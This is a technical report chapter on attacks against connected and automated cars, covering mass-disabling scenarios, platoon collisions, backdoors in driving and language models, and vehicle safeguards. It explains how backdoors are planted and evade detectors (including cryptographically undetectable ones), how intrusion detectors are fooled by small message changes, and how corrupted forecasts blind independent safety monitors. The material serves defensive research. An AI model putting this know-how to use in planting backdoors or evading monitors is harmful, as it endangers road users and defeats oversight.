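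The threshold of 13 is about 10% of the cars that the streets can hold, or about 30% of those on the road in moderate traffic. Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each had around 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. The researchers calculated that a rush-hour attack on all the cars of any one of these companies would have over a 40% chance of breaking up the street network, and an attack on two companies would have over a 95% chance. If 20 separate networks each served 5% of the connected cars, an attack on one of them would have less than a 10% chance of breaking up the street network.

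These figures depend on several assumptions:

- Every car from the company is connected, and the attack works on all of them. Many older cars have no connection, so a real attack would need a manufacturer with a larger share of the traffic.
- The hacked cars stop instantly and stay in their lanes. A car that loses drive power can often coast to the kerb, and people can push it or tow it away.
- The stopped cars are spread evenly along the road, whereas traffic in a city bunches up at junctions.
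- Nobody crashes. If many cars really stopped dead, others would run into them, and the wrecks would block more lanes.

The second assumption makes the attack look worse than it would be, and the last makes it look milder. The figure of 13 cars per kilometre is better treated as an order of magnitude than as a threshold for city planning.

Smaller attacks can still do serious damage if they last. Vivek told Ornes that in later simulations, which followed traffic over time, hacking 5% of the cars could gridlock a five-by-five grid of streets within 15 minutes. The simulations include the ordinary queues that the percolation formula leaves out.

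Ornes also reports that Miller and Valasek found 2,695 vehicles on the road at the same time with the flaw they had used on the Jeep, though presumably not all in one city. That is slightly more than the 2,500 disabled cars in the Manhattan model. Those cars left over 95% of the street connections intact, although in one run they blocked more than 70% of the roads just south of Central Park. FCA US's faulty 2025 update affected even more Jeeps, but they lost power at different times and places.

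#### Attacks on cars that keep moving

The Manhattan model deals with cars that stop. *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) instead simulates an attack on a platoon, a line of automated cars that follow one another closely. It attacks three of them at once:

- The fourth car receives false data that make the car ahead seem 60 m closer than it is.
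- The fifth accelerates at a constant 2 m/s², and hits the fourth 25 seconds after the attack begins.
- The eighth stops detecting the cars ahead, behaves as if it were leading the platoon, speeds up and hits the seventh within five seconds.

An acceleration of 2 m/s² is no more than ordinary cruise control may use at higher speeds, so a limit on acceleration alone would not have prevented the first collision. A driver paying attention would probably have braked during those 25 seconds. Drivers have much less time to brake before the collision after five seconds, especially if they have stopped watching the road because the car drives itself.

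An attacker may be able to make cars brake without controlling any of them, by corrupting the radio warnings that some connected cars can send to those behind when they brake hard. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) describes a framework for studying such attacks. It links a simulation of the radio messages to a simulation of the traffic, so a corrupted message can change how the simulated cars move, and their new positions affect the rest of the simulation. A model that calculates the traffic first and adds the attack afterwards would leave out these effects.

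### The record of confirmed harm

People have already used remote access to disable other people's cars, as the former dealership employee did in Texas in 2010. According to Ornes, a hacker known as L&M reported in April 2019 having broken into tracking apps linked to tens of thousands of cars whose users had never changed the default password. L&M could have turned the cars off.

A confirmed injury from a malicious command to brake or accelerate would be much more serious, but specialists have not pointed to one. In 2025, Kaspersky's specialists knew of no such attack. Vivek and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there was no precedent for hacking vehicles on a large scale. Both statements are based on what these specialists had heard of, which is weaker evidence than a systematic search of crash investigations.

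Even a thorough search could miss an attack, because it can look like an everyday accident. US regulators estimate that drivers cause about 16,000 crashes a year by pressing the accelerator instead of the brake. An investigator who finds that a car sped up into a wall, with no mechanical fault, has good reason to suspect the driver. Honda dealers often couldn't reproduce braking that owners said had happened repeatedly, and a one-time attack would be even harder to reproduce. The attacker's code could also erase itself, as in the 2010 tests.

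An attack on thousands of cars would be hard to miss. Tesla, for example, traced the false braking caused by its 2021 update in less than a day. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore fairly strong evidence that nobody has carried out a large attack on moving cars. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has attacked one person's car, because such an attack might leave only a damaged car and a driver whose account nobody believes.

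## Testing software and models for backdoors

An attack on one car can pass for an accident, so it is much better to find a backdoor before the car goes on sale. Carmakers already test cars on roads, on tracks and in simulators. Those tests measure how a car copes with likely conditions, so they can miss a backdoor that an attacker has designed to respond to something the car is unlikely to meet before the attack.

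### What 10,000 clean scenes prove

Suppose a driving model handles 10,000 test scenes without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the scenes are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^10,000. This chance falls to 5% when

(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / 10,000 = 0.03%

If the failure rate were above about 0.03%, the testers would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, so they can be 95% confident that the rate is below that.

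The scenes have to be independent, so 10,000 consecutive images from one drive are much weaker evidence. They also have to come from the same mix of conditions as the driving that the figure describes, and a backdoor can pass the test because those conditions rarely include its trigger. If a trigger appears by chance in one scene in a million, 10,000 scenes have only a 1% chance of including it, and testers would need about three million for a 95% chance. If the trigger is a secret pattern that the attacker designed, ordinary driving will almost certainly never include it.

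Testing still restricts the attacker. Chen and colleagues used two cars passing at once as a trigger for sudden braking. This made up about one in 770 passes in recorded traffic, so a test programme with 10,000 passes would include it about 13 times.

Testers can also stage unusual scenes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Trying 1,000 everyday objects one at a time takes 1,000 tests, while trying every pair takes 499,500. Varying the distance, the weather or the car's speed requires even more.

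### Checking ordinary code

With ordinary code, inspectors don't have to wait for the trigger, because they can look for the instructions that respond to it.

In a source review, people and analysis programs read the code as the programmers wrote it. They can find a password built into the program or an undocumented diagnostic command. Reviewers need the supplier's permission to see the code, and they can still misjudge what they read. Volkswagen's defeat device was in a function whose name referred to engine noise, and reviewers could mistake a backdoor disguised as a programming error for an ordinary one. A review also covers only the code that the supplier hands over, which may differ from the code in the car.

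In firmware analysis, analysts copy the program out of a car's control unit, convert it into a more readable form, and trace which inputs can lead to a command such as applying the brakes. They can do this without the supplier's help, as the Volkswagen researchers did, unless encryption stops them from copying the program. The work is slow because the original names and comments are usually missing, although AI models can now do part of it. Analysts can also search hundreds of programs for a known pattern, but this search will miss a backdoor built differently.

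A reproducible build helps check whether the program in a car came from particular source code. Two parties separately compile the same source code with the same tools and compare the hashes of the resulting programs. Developers normally have to remove trivial differences first, such as build times recorded by the tools. If the hashes then match, the program very probably came from that source code. This check would probably have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, which intruders added while the company's own system was building the software. It can't expose a backdoor in the source code itself, or one that a tampered tool adds on both computers. In a car, someone also has to compare the calibration settings, since Volkswagen's settings determined whether the defeat device was active.

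A software bill of materials lists the name and version of each component in a program. It is most useful after somebody publishes a flaw. When researchers disclosed the flaws in OpenSynergy's Bluetooth software, a carmaker with complete lists could have looked up which of its models contained that software. But the list doesn't describe what each component does, and a supplier who hides a function is unlikely to list it.

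These checks are still worth doing for the software around a driving model, but they reveal little about the model itself. Its source code describes the network's structure and the training program, while the learned behaviour is in the weights. A carmaker could repeat the training with the same data and random numbers, much like a reproducible build. Matching weights would show that the originals came from that data, but the data could still contain poisoned examples.

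### Looking for a backdoor in a model

The most direct check is to examine the training data before using it. Inspectors can compare labels with images, look for the same odd object in many mislabelled scenes, and check that nobody has altered the files since the cars recorded them. Abbasi and colleagues find that data-cleaning methods work against many attacks that combine a visible patch with a wrong label. These methods are much less effective against triggers that vary between images.

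Other methods use the trained model to find suspicious examples. Activation clustering relies on the idea that a backdoored model gives the same answer to clean and poisoned examples for different reasons. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, describe how it works:

1. Run the training images through the model and record the activations, or output values, of the neurons in the layer before the last.
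2. For each label, have a program sort the recordings into two groups, so that similar ones end up together.
3. Measure how cleanly the groups separate, using the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when the groups are compact and far apart.

If a small, distinct group appears among the speed-limit signs, it may consist of stop signs with a sticker and a false label.

Spectral signatures use the same recordings but look for a direction instead of two groups. If *r* is the list of activations for one example and *r̄* is the average list for its label, the example's score is

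((*r* − *r̄*) · *v*)²

where *v* is the direction in which the activations vary most. Poisoned examples should lie far out in this direction, so the defender discards the highest scorers and trains the model again. Both methods need the poisoned training data, which a carmaker that buys a finished model may never see.

Such a buyer can try to reconstruct the trigger. The best-known method, Neural Cleanse, takes each possible label *k* in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to every image:

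minimise ‖*m* ⊙ *δ*‖₁ subject to *f*((1 − *m*) ⊙ *x* + *m* ⊙ *δ*) = *k* for all images *x*

Here *f* is the model, *m* marks where the patch goes, *δ* is its appearance, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Making the model classify every sign as a speed-limit sign should normally take a large patch. If a tiny one is enough, the model probably has a backdoor. The method assumes that one patch works on every image and that the model chooses from a list of labels. These assumptions don't hold for a speed controller, which outputs a number, or for a trigger such as two cars passing at once, which isn't a patch.

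A defender can try to remove the backdoor by pruning, which means running clean images through the model, deleting the neurons that hardly respond to them, and retraining the rest on clean data to recover lost accuracy. This can work well if the backdoor has its own neurons, like those that responded only to the sticker in the first traffic-sign experiment. If the backdoor shares neurons with ordinary driving, the defender can't prune it without making the model drive worse.

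### Results on driving models

Wang and colleagues tried activation clustering and spectral signatures on their ring-road controller, but neither method separated the poisoned examples from the genuine ones. The silhouette score was 0.75 for the poisoned data and 0.74 for the genuine data. They had chosen trigger values that resembled normal traffic, so the result shows that an attacker who prepares for these methods can evade them. The methods may still work on controllers in other cases.

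Chen and colleagues found that smoothing the recorded actions weakened only the braking backdoor. They also tried a training method that adds random noise and limits how much unusual examples can change the model, but every triggered journey still failed, whether the backdoor action was braking or turning left. They suggest that the limit did not affect the poisoned examples because those examples did not change the model in an unusual enough way.

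Retraining had the best result. When Ni and colleagues retrained their language model to remove the football backdoor, the attack success rate generally fell as they used more clean images, to as low as zero. This result covers only one model and one trigger. The traffic-sign backdoor partly survived retraining, but the researchers in that case retrained only the last layers.

Pruning has done poorly on related models. *TrojanTO* (2025) reports tests on models that plan a series of control actions, though apparently not for driving. Removing the neurons with the smallest weights did not weaken the backdoor. Removing those that reacted most strongly to the trigger weakened the backdoor slightly but badly damaged normal performance, even though the defender must know the trigger to use this method.

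A model may also change between inspection and use. Developers often compress models by storing each weight with fewer digits, so that they run faster on small computers. Pandey and Ye tested five detection methods on two backdoored models, one for traffic signs and one for small everyday images. At full precision the methods detected 20% of the backdoors, presumably two out of ten attempts. After ordinary 8-bit compression they detected none, while the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time. There were too few attempts to estimate how much compression reduces detection. The 20% detection rate at full precision is at least as worrying, because these backdoors were of the oldest and simplest kind. Inspecting only the full-precision model isn't safe either, since other researchers have built backdoors that stay inactive until compression.

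### Why published detection scores don't compare

Papers that introduce a defence usually report much better results than these. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) examined why in *SoK*. They surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, then tested 15 defences (16 according to the abstract) against five attacks. They used four kinds of network and three sets of images: handwritten digits, small pictures in 100 categories, and ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 categories. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

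Few defences worked on all three datasets. One called PDB kept accuracy near 99% and attack success below 10% on the digits, but failed completely on ImageNet. Only Metasift, which selects clean data before training begins, worked well on ImageNet, keeping attack success at 1% or less and accuracy between about 66% and 80%. On the small pictures, however, the model with Metasift was right only 12.6% of the time, even when there was no attack. With spectral signatures, attacks on the small pictures still succeeded 64% of the time on average when the attacker had poisoned 1% of the pictures, and 80% of the time when the attacker had poisoned 5%.

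The detection results depended just as much on the attack. Neural Cleanse and two similar methods detected backdoors that used simple patches but did not detect Narcissus, an attack that leaves every training label correct.

Abad and colleagues found several reasons why scores from different papers can't be set side by side:

- More than 73% of the defences had been tested on digits or on another set of small pictures, and only about 20% on ImageNet.
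- Only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence and tries to get around it.
- Many papers reported how far the defence reduced attack success but not the model's remaining accuracy. In the review's own tests, a defence called AIBD cut attack success to 0.1% at a 1% poisoning rate, but the model was then right only 3% of the time.
- Poisoning rates varied from paper to paper. When the reviewers ran the same test ten times, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences.

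The reviewers used each defence's default settings, which they admit probably made some defences look less effective than they are. A carmaker would adjust the settings to its own model, but without knowing what the trigger looks like, so its results may be closer to the review's than to the tuned results in the original papers. None of the review's tests involved driving, and Abbasi and colleagues warn that methods designed for models that label whole images don't automatically work on models that locate objects in a scene.

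### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Better detectors might solve some of these problems, but they can't find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that someone who trains a classifier for a client can hide a backdoor that the client has no practical way to detect. The trainer keeps a secret key that lets them make the model give the wrong answer by slightly changing almost any input.

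A backdoor is called "undetectable" here if no test that runs in a feasible time (formally, one that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem) can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. The strength of this guarantee depends on what the tester can see. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a black-box tester, who can only give the model inputs and observe its answers, and a white-box tester, who also has every weight and the training data.

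The black-box result covers any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The trainer adds a signature check to the model, similar to the one that protects a car's software updates. The model treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check changes the model's answer. Without the secret key, a tester can't produce a valid signature and so can't find an input that sets off the backdoor. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the signature check, because the construction isn't designed to hide it.

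The white-box result is much stronger but covers only two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer whose weights start as random numbers. The trainer follows the agreed procedure with the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To detect this, a tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For one of the networks, the problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A client could guard against this tampering by supplying the random numbers and demanding proof that the trainer used them. That wouldn't help a carmaker that also lets its supplier choose the data and method.

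The theorem doesn't prove that every backdoor in a driving model is undetectable. It assumes an attacker who controls the training and makes small, exact changes to the model's input, which would be hard to do through a camera lens. The white-box backdoor may also give its owner no real advantage. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that in the lattice version, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the owner's do.

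More recently, Bogdanov and his colleagues extended white-box undetectability to deep networks with a fixed, random first layer, which are closer to practical models. Even with unlimited computing power, a tester could do only slightly better than chance at telling whether such a network has a backdoor. The backdoor makes the model treat two different inputs as nearly the same, which could hide something from a detector.

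In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in standard image classifiers, including some that recognize traffic signs. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing. But the paper's proof of undetectability compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise in its weights, so it doesn't rule out detection by a buyer who has the original itself. The backdoored models also lost about 1.5 to 8 percentage points of accuracy, which a buyer with a good benchmark might notice.

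A backdoor is harder to hide when the attacker can only poison the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if a model can learn its trigger from false labels, so can a defender. The defender can run the attacker's own training procedure on labelled examples, and needs no more of them than the attacker used. If the trigger is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the poisoned model can't learn it either.

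Kaneko's experiments on language models agreed with the proof. But the proof is about reconstructing a trigger, not detecting that one exists, and the defender first needs examples that contain the trigger. For a driving model, these might come from recordings of crashes. If the attacker used hundreds of poisoned scenes, investigators might not have enough recordings until the backdoor had been triggered in many cars.

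### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs without your needing to know whether any are there, and credit the comparison to one of the 2022 theorem's authors.

The paper's example is a program that adds numbers but gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y* safely, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program calculate *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. The random number cancels out. All three calculations are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so the user can find the correct answer by repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result. With 101 repetitions, the chance that the correct answer lacks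 a majority is only about 1%. Corrupting the answer to one particular sum doesn't help an attacker, because the program almost never has to calculate that sum directly.

This approach works only if the right answer to one question can be calculated from the answers to other, random questions. The 2024 paper proves that it works when the correct answers come close to certain simple mathematical functions, such as linear functions and polynomials. Nobody has shown that driving has such a structure, and there is no known way to calculate the right response to a cyclist ahead from a model's responses to a random set of other scenes.

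The 2022 paper also analyses a simpler method: adding random noise to the input several times and averaging the model's outputs. This neutralises a trigger that changes the input only slightly, provided the noise is larger than those changes. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can choose a bigger trigger. In driving, the trigger may be a balloon or another car, and noise strong enough to hide a balloon would also hide much of the information the model needs.

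Retraining on clean data can also remove a backdoor without anyone finding it, and Ni's football experiment is the best evidence of this in a driving model. But it isn't guaranteed to work. The 2022 paper proves that a trainer can rebuild any network so that the usual retraining method leaves its weights unchanged. A carmaker would probably notice that such a model had stopped learning, but a backdoor that survived most retraining while the weights still changed would be harder to notice.

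Choudhary and colleagues conclude that researchers should put more work into neutralising backdoors without identifying them. A carmaker can also contain a backdoor by limiting what the model can do, and by adding a separate system that can brake when the model fails to, whatever the reason.

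## Vehicle safeguards against malicious commands

If an attacker takes over a car's touchscreen unit and requests full braking at motorway speed, a well-protected car has several safeguards between that unit and the brakes, any one of which could stop the request. An insider who can use the carmaker's signing keys is the hardest attacker to stop, because most of the safeguards are software that a signed update can change.

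### Separate networks and the gateway

If the touchscreen and the brakes are on different buses, the request has to pass through a gateway. Some cars have many buses. In *CarDS*, Hellemans, Hamborg and colleagues (2025) recorded the traffic in a 2020 electric car with ten CAN buses and six automotive Ethernet buses, which are faster than CAN.

The strictest gateway has a list of the messages that may cross from each bus to another, and drops everything else. It can also block diagnostic commands while the car is moving. This stops an attacker who controls only the touchscreen unit or has tapped a wire on its bus, but not one who controls a unit connected to both sides of the gateway, as the Jeep's touchscreen unit was. The gateway also passes forged messages if their type is on the list. An insider with signing keys can change the list, or bypass the gateway by putting malicious code directly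 into the brake unit.

### A counter and a tag on every message

A brake unit can reject forged requests if genuine senders add a short cryptographic tag to their messages. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024), an industry standard, describes the method:

1. The sender and the receiver share a secret key, and a counter goes up with every message.
2. The sender puts the message's identifier, its data and the full counter through a function that depends on the key. The result is the tag.
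3. The sender transmits the data, the last few bits of the counter and the first part of the tag.
4. The receiver works out the full counter, repeats the calculation and discards the message if the tags differ.

The counter stops an attacker from recording a genuine braking request and sending it again later, because the old tag no longer matches. The counter also has to survive a restart, or old recordings could become valid again. *Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness* (2026) notes that AUTOSAR leaves this to implementers.

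AUTOSAR's profile for CAN uses a 28-bit authentication tag, so a random guess has about a 1 in 268 million chance of being right. An attacker who sent 1,000 guesses a second would succeed about once every three days. With the 24-bit tag in another profile, the chance is about 1 in 16.8 million, and the same attacker would succeed about every five hours. A guess is more likely to succeed if the receiver tries several counter values before discarding a message, as the standard allows. However, each correct guess gets only one message accepted, and sustained braking would probably take many. The US standards institute NIST considers 64 bits sufficient against guessing.

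The tags are short because a classic CAN message holds at most 8 bytes of data, and the tag and counter bits take up 4 of them. On a bus that carries 500,000 bits per second, adding them to a 4-byte message lengthens it from about 79 bits to 111 and delays it by 0.06 milliseconds. A car at 30 m/s travels 2 mm in that time. Calculating the tag takes more time, depending on the chip. Bandwidth is a bigger problem than delay, because if the data already fill all 8 bytes, the sender has to put the tag in a second message, which adds about 70% to the traffic for that message. CAN FD, a newer version of the bus, allows up to 64 bytes and has room for a full 128-bit tag.

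Authentication stops an attacker who has reached the bus without a key, such as someone with a laptop or a spliced wire, but not one who controls a unit that holds the key. Every unit that checks a message normally has the same key as the sender, so any of them can forge it. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) considers letting the real sender broadcast an alert when another unit impersonates it, but an attacker could send false alerts to disrupt the network. Digital signatures would prevent the forgery because only the sender would have the secret key. However, AUTOSAR notes that a signature can't be shortened the way an authentication tag can, and common signatures are around 64 bytes long.

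A tag also can't guarantee that a genuine message arrives. An attacker who floods the bus or silences a unit could keep an emergency-braking request from reaching the brakes. *SoK: Kicking CAN Down the Road* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 150 papers on CAN security, 107 of which contributed defences. Of these, 88 mainly protected messages from forgery or alteration, and only five mainly protected their delivery. It traced none of the remaining gaps to a cause unique to CAN, so changing to a newer bus won't close them by itself.

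### Secure start-up and updates

An attacker without the message key may try to reprogram a unit that has it. Secure boot makes this harder. When the unit switches on, a small program that nobody can alter checks the signature on the next program before running it, and each program then checks the one after it. This would have blocked the altered firmware that Miller and Valasek put on the Jeep's second chip. It doesn't stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw in a genuine program that is already running, though a restart may clear the attacker's code from memory.

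*Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on the protected hardware that stores a car's cryptographic keys, describes how carmakers sign software. The carmaker keeps a root key that authorises other keys, which sign the software. Anyone who obtains a signing key can produce malicious software that cars will accept, both at start-up and in an update.

Uptane, an update system for cars introduced in 2016, is meant to limit the damage from one stolen key. *Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2024) explains that Uptane keeps the signing keys offline, separate from the servers that distribute updates. One server, the director, selects the software for each car, and a separate store holds the signed files. The car checks the signed information from both. According to *ASSURED* (2018), the framework behind Uptane can also require keys from several people for a single approval.

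An intruder who takes over the distribution server therefore can't sign new software, and a single insider may not be able to either. But these protections depend on keeping the two parts of the system separate. *ScalOTA* (2023), another update design, assumes that no attacker controls both servers at once. That assumption is reasonable for most intruders, but less so for a government that can pressure the whole company. Requiring several signatures also doesn't help if a programmer hid the malicious function before anyone signed the file, unless a signer reviews the code.

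#### Going back to an older version

An attacker may try to install an old version of the software that has a valid signature and a known flaw. Uptane uses version numbers to prevent this, although *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019) reports that two groups of researchers found the check inside the car inadequate. But the manufacturer must also be able to restore an earlier version when an update fails, as Tesla needed to in 2021. It can sign the earlier version again under a new version number, provided it has no dangerous flaw.

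A staged release, which sends an update to a small group of cars first, limits the damage from a faulty update. FCA US logged 111 calls for assistance within five days over an update that affected about 24,000 Jeeps. If it had started with 1,000 cars, the same rate would have produced four or five calls. So few calls are easy to overlook, but someone looking for a pattern could notice them and halt the release. A staged release does not protect against hidden code that stays inactive until it receives a signal, because the attacker can wait to send the signal until every car has the update.

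Watching a first group of cars before updating the rest also takes time. USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026) summarises a talk by André Weimerskirch of Block Harbor Cybersecurity, who said that AI makes it necessary to deploy software updates in hours instead of months and to update cars' firewalls within minutes. A carmaker that hurries to fix a flaw has less time to watch the first group.

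### Detecting an intrusion

An intrusion detector monitors the bus for messages that don't fit the usual traffic. It can sometimes catch an attacker who has the right key, because it checks the timing and content of messages as well as who sent them. Extra messages are fairly easy to detect by their timing. In a masquerade attack, the attacker silences the genuine sender and transmits at its normal rate, much as Miller and Valasek did in 2016, so the detector has to find anomalies in the data the messages carry.

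In *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026) ran five published detectors on seven sets of recordings, six of them from real cars. The next table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks detected and the share of normal traffic not flagged. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Detector | What it examines | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNGram | Order of messages | 99.8% (Volvo V40) | 50.0% (Kia Soul) |
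| AssocRules | Relationships between messages | 98.8% (Hyundai Sonata) | 50.0% (Kia Soul) |
| MBA-OCSVM | Message types and how often they occur | 98.3% (Hyundai Sonata) | 56.6% (Volvo V40) |
| CANShield | Values such as speed, over time | 91.5% (synthetic data) | 58.8% (a real car) |
| CANet | Values such as speed, over time | 91.0% (synthetic data) | 66.0% (a real car) |

Each detector did well on data its inventors had used, but often did much worse on other data. Some of the worst results may be too low, because the documentation for the Kia recordings doesn't always match the actual attack times. Other results are probably too high, because the researchers set the alarm threshold of each detector that outputs a score to the level that worked best on each dataset, which a carmaker can't do for an attack it hasn't seen.

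These results are uneven partly because detectors learn shortcuts. Lazeski, Zohner and colleagues (2026), in *On the Real-World Applicability of Automotive CAN Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained simple models whose rules a person can read, and found that many had learned quirks of the recordings instead of signs of an attack. In the Hyundai recordings, for example, the car was driving during the normal CAN traffic and standing still during the attacks.

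*Phantom of the Masquerade* (2026) reports better results on masquerade attacks from a neural network that analyzes how messages relate to each other. Across five types of attack, the network scored from 0.831 to 0.999, where the score is the probability that it rates a random stretch of attack traffic as more suspicious than a random stretch of normal traffic. The network took 2 to 6 milliseconds to process each stretch.

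An attacker who knows the detector can also alter messages to evade it. Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, tested five detectors on traffic from a real car on rollers. All five missed significantly more attacks when each byte of a message, which can range from 0 to 255, was changed by at most 1 or 5. The researchers did not check that the altered messages would still have had the intended effect on the car, so the result may overstate what an attacker could do.

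#### False alarms per hour

Even a very low false-alarm rate can be too high for a car. *FAV-NSS* (2025) ran a detector on automotive test hardware and replayed the Hyundai recordings to it. The detector raised 7 false alarms in 103,176 normal messages, or 0.007%, and took about 5 milliseconds to reach a decision.

The electric car used by Hellemans and colleagues produced about 397 million CAN messages in just over nine hours, or about 12,000 a second. At a false-alarm rate of 0.007% per message, a detector monitoring all the car's buses would raise roughly 3,000 false alarms an hour. To limit false alarms to one per 1,000 hours of driving, it could wrongly flag only about one message in 44 billion. A real system would probably wait for several suspicious messages before raising an alarm, which reduces false alarms but gives the attacker more time.

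The number of false alarms a detector raises limits how the car can respond to a suspicious message. If the detector only reports the message to the carmaker, a false alarm wastes an analyst's time. If it blocks the message, a false alarm could stop a genuine request for emergency braking. Desai, Dai and colleagues (2025) take the second approach in *Stateful Behavior Inference and Runtime Enforcement for Vehicle Network Security*. Their system learns which behaviour to expect in each driving situation, identifies the sending unit by characteristics of its transmissions, and enforces the expected behaviour. They evaluated it on a Toyota Prius and in a simulator.

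Detectors offer little protection against an insider who puts malicious code into the unit that normally requests braking. The request comes from the right unit, with the right tag and at the right time, and only its content is wrong. The insider may also be able to update the detector.

### Limits at the brakes and the motor

The brake unit can refuse braking requests harsher than the requesting function ever needs. Suppose it limits cruise-control requests to 3.5 m/s². Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s with a 1.5-second gap (45 m) when a malicious command makes the front car brake at that limit. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s².

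- While the second driver reacts, the gap shrinks by ½ × 3.5 × 1.5² = 3.9 m, and the first car slows to 24.75 m/s.
- The second car is now 5.25 m/s faster but slows by 3.5 m/s more each second, so the cars reach the same speed after another 1.5 seconds. The gap shrinks by a further 5.25² / (2 × 3.5) = 3.9 m.
- The cars are then 45 − 7.9 = 37 m apart, and the gap grows from there.

Without the limit, the first car could brake at 9 m/s² and the second would hit it at about 14 m/s. The limit also protects drivers behind who aren't paying attention. With this gap, the second driver can take up to 3.6 seconds to react, compared with about one second if the first car brakes at 9 m/s².

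The same limit would make automatic emergency braking (AEB) much less useful. If a car doing 60 km/h starts to brake 20 m from a pedestrian, it stops after about 15 m when decelerating at 9 m/s². At 3.5 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at 42 km/h. The brake unit therefore has to accept stronger requests from AEB, and an attacker who can imitate AEB gets around the limit.

A time limit on emergency braking is a possible compromise, but no limit can both make an attack harmless and allow every emergency stop. Two seconds of braking at 9 m/s² can stop a car from 65 km/h. If a malicious command braked the car at motorway speed for two seconds before the brakes released, the car behind in the example would lose about 32 m of its 45 m gap but would not hit anything. The brake unit would also have to block repeated bursts. If there were a real stationary lorry ahead, however, the same limit would release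 the brakes while the car was still travelling at 12 m/s (43 km/h).

The motor controller is easier to protect than the brakes, because a car seldom needs violent acceleration to avoid a crash. The controller can limit how quickly torque rises in response to an automated request, and ignore the request while the driver is braking. These limits prevent a forged message or a backdoored driving model from causing sudden acceleration, but someone who can install new software in the controller can remove them. A limit built into the hardware would stop that attacker too, but the manufacturer could not correct it with an update.

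### An independent monitor for the driving model

A brake unit can tell how strong a request is, but not whether the road ahead justifies it. An independent safety monitor checks a driving model's command against the car's surroundings, then passes it on or replaces it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) expresses the rule as

*u* = *u*_nom if *u*_nom is in *U*_adm, otherwise *u*_safe

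Here *u*_nom is the original command, *U*_adm is the set of permitted commands, and *u*_safe is the replacement, which in that framework slows the car and keeps it in its lane. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that cars in which a learned model plans the driving will probably need such a monitor, because most public evidence of their safety comes from benchmarks rather than proofs.

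The permitted commands can come from simple physics. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) limits a car's speed under adaptive cruise control to

*v*_safe = √(*v*_f² + 2*b*(*d* − *s*))

where *v*_f is the speed of the car ahead, *d* is the distance to it, *s* is the distance to keep, and *b* is the braking available. Take *b* = 6 m/s² and *s* = 10 m. If the car ahead is 40 m away and doing 20 m/s, the limit is √(400 + 360) = 27.6 m/s. A car doing 30 m/s must slow down, even if its driving model commands it to accelerate.

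This calculation is reliable only if the distance is accurate. If the monitor gets the distance from the same corrupted sensor data as the model, and those data show the car ahead 100 m away, the limit rises to 38.5 m/s and the monitor allows the acceleration. If the data omit the car ahead, the monitor applies no limit.

A safety monitor can miss a dangerous path if it relies on a corrupted forecast. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes monitors that compare a planned path with the predicted movements of other road users and switch to a fallback controller if the path is dangerous. In the BadDreamer attack, the poisoned model erased a delivery rider from its forecast. If the monitor used that forecast, it would not detect the rider. *Drive the Thoughts* proposes checking whether the path agrees with the model's own written reasoning, but a backdoor that altered the path and the reasoning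 consistently would pass that check.

To catch these failures, the monitor needs its own sensor, such as a radar, and software that doesn't depend on the driving model. Using a different supplier for the monitor is also safer, because an insider at a single supplier could corrupt both the monitor and the driving model. Someone with signing keys for the whole car could still replace the monitor.

#### Checking that hard braking is necessary

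A limit on speed doesn't prevent unnecessary braking, since a car that brakes for no reason stays below it. The monitor therefore needs a second rule. The braking needed to slow down to the speed of whatever is ahead is roughly

*a* = (*v*² − *v*_f²) / (2(*d* − *s*))

For a car at 30 m/s and a stationary object 200 m away, this gives 2.4 m/s², so the monitor can reduce a request for 9 m/s². If the object is 60 m away, the result is 9 m/s², and the request is justified. This handles the conflict with AEB better than a fixed limit because it allows strong braking when an independent sensor confirms the need.

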